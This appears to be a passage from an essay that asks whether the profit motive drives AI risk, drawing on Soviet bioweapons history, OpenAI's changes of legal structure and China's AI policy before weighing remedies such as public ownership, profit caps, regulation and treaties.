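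The programme recruited and kept staff in several ways. In the late 1930s the secret police arrested many microbiologists, partly to use their expertise cheaply, and some willingly went on working at the same institutes after their release. By the 1970s recruiters relied more on ambition and patriotism. In *Biohazard*, Alibek describes how a polite stranger interviewed him when he was a 25-year-old military medical student and offered him secret work for the Council of Ministers, the Soviet government. He assumed the man was hiding something but was "too flattered by his attention to care". A KGB officer later gave him a five-minute talk about the treaty and said the Americans were lying about keeping it, and nobody in authority raised a question of ethics with him again.

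Alibek and some of the other young doctors were troubled that they were turning diseases into weapons. Four months into his training he asked his father, a decorated veteran, to get him transferred. The defence minister replied that the country could not spare him. Alibek was soon proud to be thought irreplaceable, and he enjoyed the laboratory work. Nobody in his training group left, and he became the programme's top scientific manager.

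Serguei Popov, a geneticist, was a sincere socialist who was afraid of America. In Technology Review's *The Knowledge* (2006), he says that managers would invite a scientist to join "a very interesting project", and that refusing would end the scientist's career. Popov accepted, and within a year he went from supervising a dozen people to 50, with almost unlimited staff available to him. He later felt he could not refuse an order because of what might happen to his family.

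Money played a part in this system. The institutes had "lucrative funding" and at their peak employed tens of thousands of people, according to the National Academies' *Biological Science and Biotechnology in Russia* (2006). Alibek's wife put up with his secrecy because he was an officer in line for state favours. But rank, staff and security provided much of the incentive that stock provides in San Francisco, and a scientist who wanted to leave had far more to fear than losing unvested shares.

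The collapse of the Soviet Union also roughly shows what happens when pay stops. The state stopped paying salaries, and Popov, broke and with a family to feed, left for Britain. The institute at Obolensk lost 54% of its staff between 1990 and 1996 but only 28% of its scientists with PhDs, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Those scientists may have been more attached to the work than other staff, or less able to find other jobs. We can't estimate a labour supply elasticity from these figures, because Russia was also cancelling the weapons work and cutting staff while its economy collapsed.

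The programme also gives reason to doubt that a government will be careful because it has to deal with the damage. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia admitted the truth only after the Soviet Union fell. The Manhattan Project did not warn people living downwind of its first test either. Secrecy protected both governments from public anger that might have made them more careful. A democratic government in peacetime would probably face more scrutiny, but it might also classify its AI work.

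### OpenAI's three legal forms

The weapons programmes show that governments can pay for dangerous research. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that relied on donors instead of a government. They pledged $1 billion but eventually gave about $130 million. Meanwhile, its leaders concluded that models would keep improving with greater size and computing power, and that they would need billions of dollars to keep up with Google.

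In 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their profits. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion a few months later. OpenAI said it needed the money for cloud computing and supercomputers, and to attract and keep talented people.

OpenAI removed the cap on profits in October 2025, after six years, when it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit kept control of the board and about 26% of the shares. Microsoft got about 27%, and staff and other investors held the rest. The Japanese investor SoftBank had made part of its investment conditional on the change.

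A rough calculation suggests that the need for capital mattered more than individual greed. OpenAI has about 4,000 staff, and wages are the main part of their pay that costs the company cash. If those wages are about $1 million a year each, as in the London office, giving them up would save $20 billion between 2026 and 2030. That is 7% of the $278 billion gap in the company's forecasts for those years, so OpenAI would need outside money even if its researchers worked for nothing.

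Individual pay was still part of the reason for the change, because a nonprofit could not offer stock to compete with Google's. OpenAI could also have stayed small and studied safety with donors' money, but its leaders believed that only a laboratory at the frontier would influence how the technology turned out.

Like Ovchinnikov, OpenAI's leaders wanted expensive equipment for at least partly scientific reasons and found patrons to pay for it. The Communist Party wanted weapons in exchange, and Microsoft and SoftBank wanted a financial return. Without such patrons, scientists would have worked more slowly and on a smaller scale, whatever their motives.

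### China's mixture of state and market

Both sides of the dispute cite China. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, which startled Chinese officials. A year later the government published a plan to make China the world's leading centre of AI by 2030. It has since put public money into AI and chips, including a fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for the chip industry in 2024. The government's aims include military strength, economic growth and control at home, and it would still have these aims if private companies were abolished. This supports the critics who blame competition for the danger.

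But private companies, not the government, have built the best Chinese models. Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, developed one leading family of models, and the hedge fund High-Flyer paid for another, DeepSeek, out of its profits. In 2025 Alibaba alone promised to spend 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years, more than the state's entire chip fund. So even where the state has a strong interest in AI, private owners are responsible for much of the pace of its development.

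Some observers also think that China's leaders care less about general AI than about narrower tools, such as facial recognition, that help them keep control. Since 2023 companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering many chatbots to the public, so a government that worries about unrest can evidently slow companies down. But these rules mainly concern what chatbots say, and a government that is strict about political speech may still be relaxed about a military system that could escape control.

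Companies and governments also push each other to race. An American company's success at the game of Go helped prompt a Chinese government plan for AI, and American companies now cite China as a reason not to slow down. If one country removed the profit motive, its government would still face the same rival, and would perhaps be more anxious about it.

### Which remedies act on the cause

The fourth premise of the capitalism argument is that changing the rewards would reduce the danger. Paying researchers less would do very little to reduce it, because the weapons programmes recruited people without making them rich, and wages are a small part of the money frontier AI companies need to raise.

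Public ownership would do more. It would remove investors' pressure for returns, and a single national laboratory would end the race between companies in that country. AI development would probably also be slower. To match the $700 billion that companies are spending on AI in 2026, the American government would have to spend almost as much as it does on its armed forces. The Manhattan Project cost about a twentieth of that $700 billion in total, in today's money.

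However, a government that took over the companies out of fear of China might value being first as highly as investors do. In the example, the prize would still be $400 billion and both sides would still hurry. Critics inside the laboratory could also be in Rotblat's position, bound by a duty of secrecy instead of a non-disparagement agreement. Public ownership is therefore safer only if the public can see what the laboratory is doing and the government does not believe it is in an arms race.

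A limit on profits lowers the value of the prize. If it cut the prize in the example from $400 billion to $100 billion, hurrying would gain a developer $30 billion and cost it $50 billion, so both developers would be careful. OpenAI's experience suggests that a company cannot keep such a limit on its own, because investors can take their money to a rival without one. A law that applied to every company would solve that problem within one country. Its main effect would be to reduce investment in computing power, because investors could earn less from it. A very high cap, like OpenAI's original one, would hardly discourage them.

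Regulation would restrain developers whatever their motives, whether they want to cure disease or become billionaires. In the example, a developer would do better to be careful if it expected to lose more than $70 billion by hurrying, perhaps because inspectors could ban the sale of an unsafe model. Regulation would be less effective against the government's own projects, and a government that feared falling behind might not enforce it strictly.

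Treaties act on the rivalry between governments, which none of the other remedies removes. The treaty on biological weapons had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union began cheating almost at once. But the Soviet programme ended after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989 and told the British and Americans about it, and their governments pressed Moscow to stop. In PBS Frontline's *Plague War*, Alibek says that if America had pressed as hard after the anthrax leak in 1979, the programme would have ended by the middle of the 1980s. His estimate is a guess, but he knew the programme from the inside. The Soviet case suggests that a treaty needs people who are free to report cheating and governments that will act on what they hear.

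An AI treaty might be easier to check in one way, because the largest AI models need enormous data centres, which inspectors could find from their electricity use. The plant where Alibek trained, by contrast, officially made pesticides, and outsiders could easily have taken it for an ordinary factory. Inspectors would still have to establish what the computers in a data centre were doing.

Governments that kept their word would also have to convince suspicious governments that they had. In August 1972 a Soviet delegation toured American weapons laboratories that were being converted to cancer research. The Soviet health minister complained that the visit was superficial, and the Soviet weapons programme went ahead.
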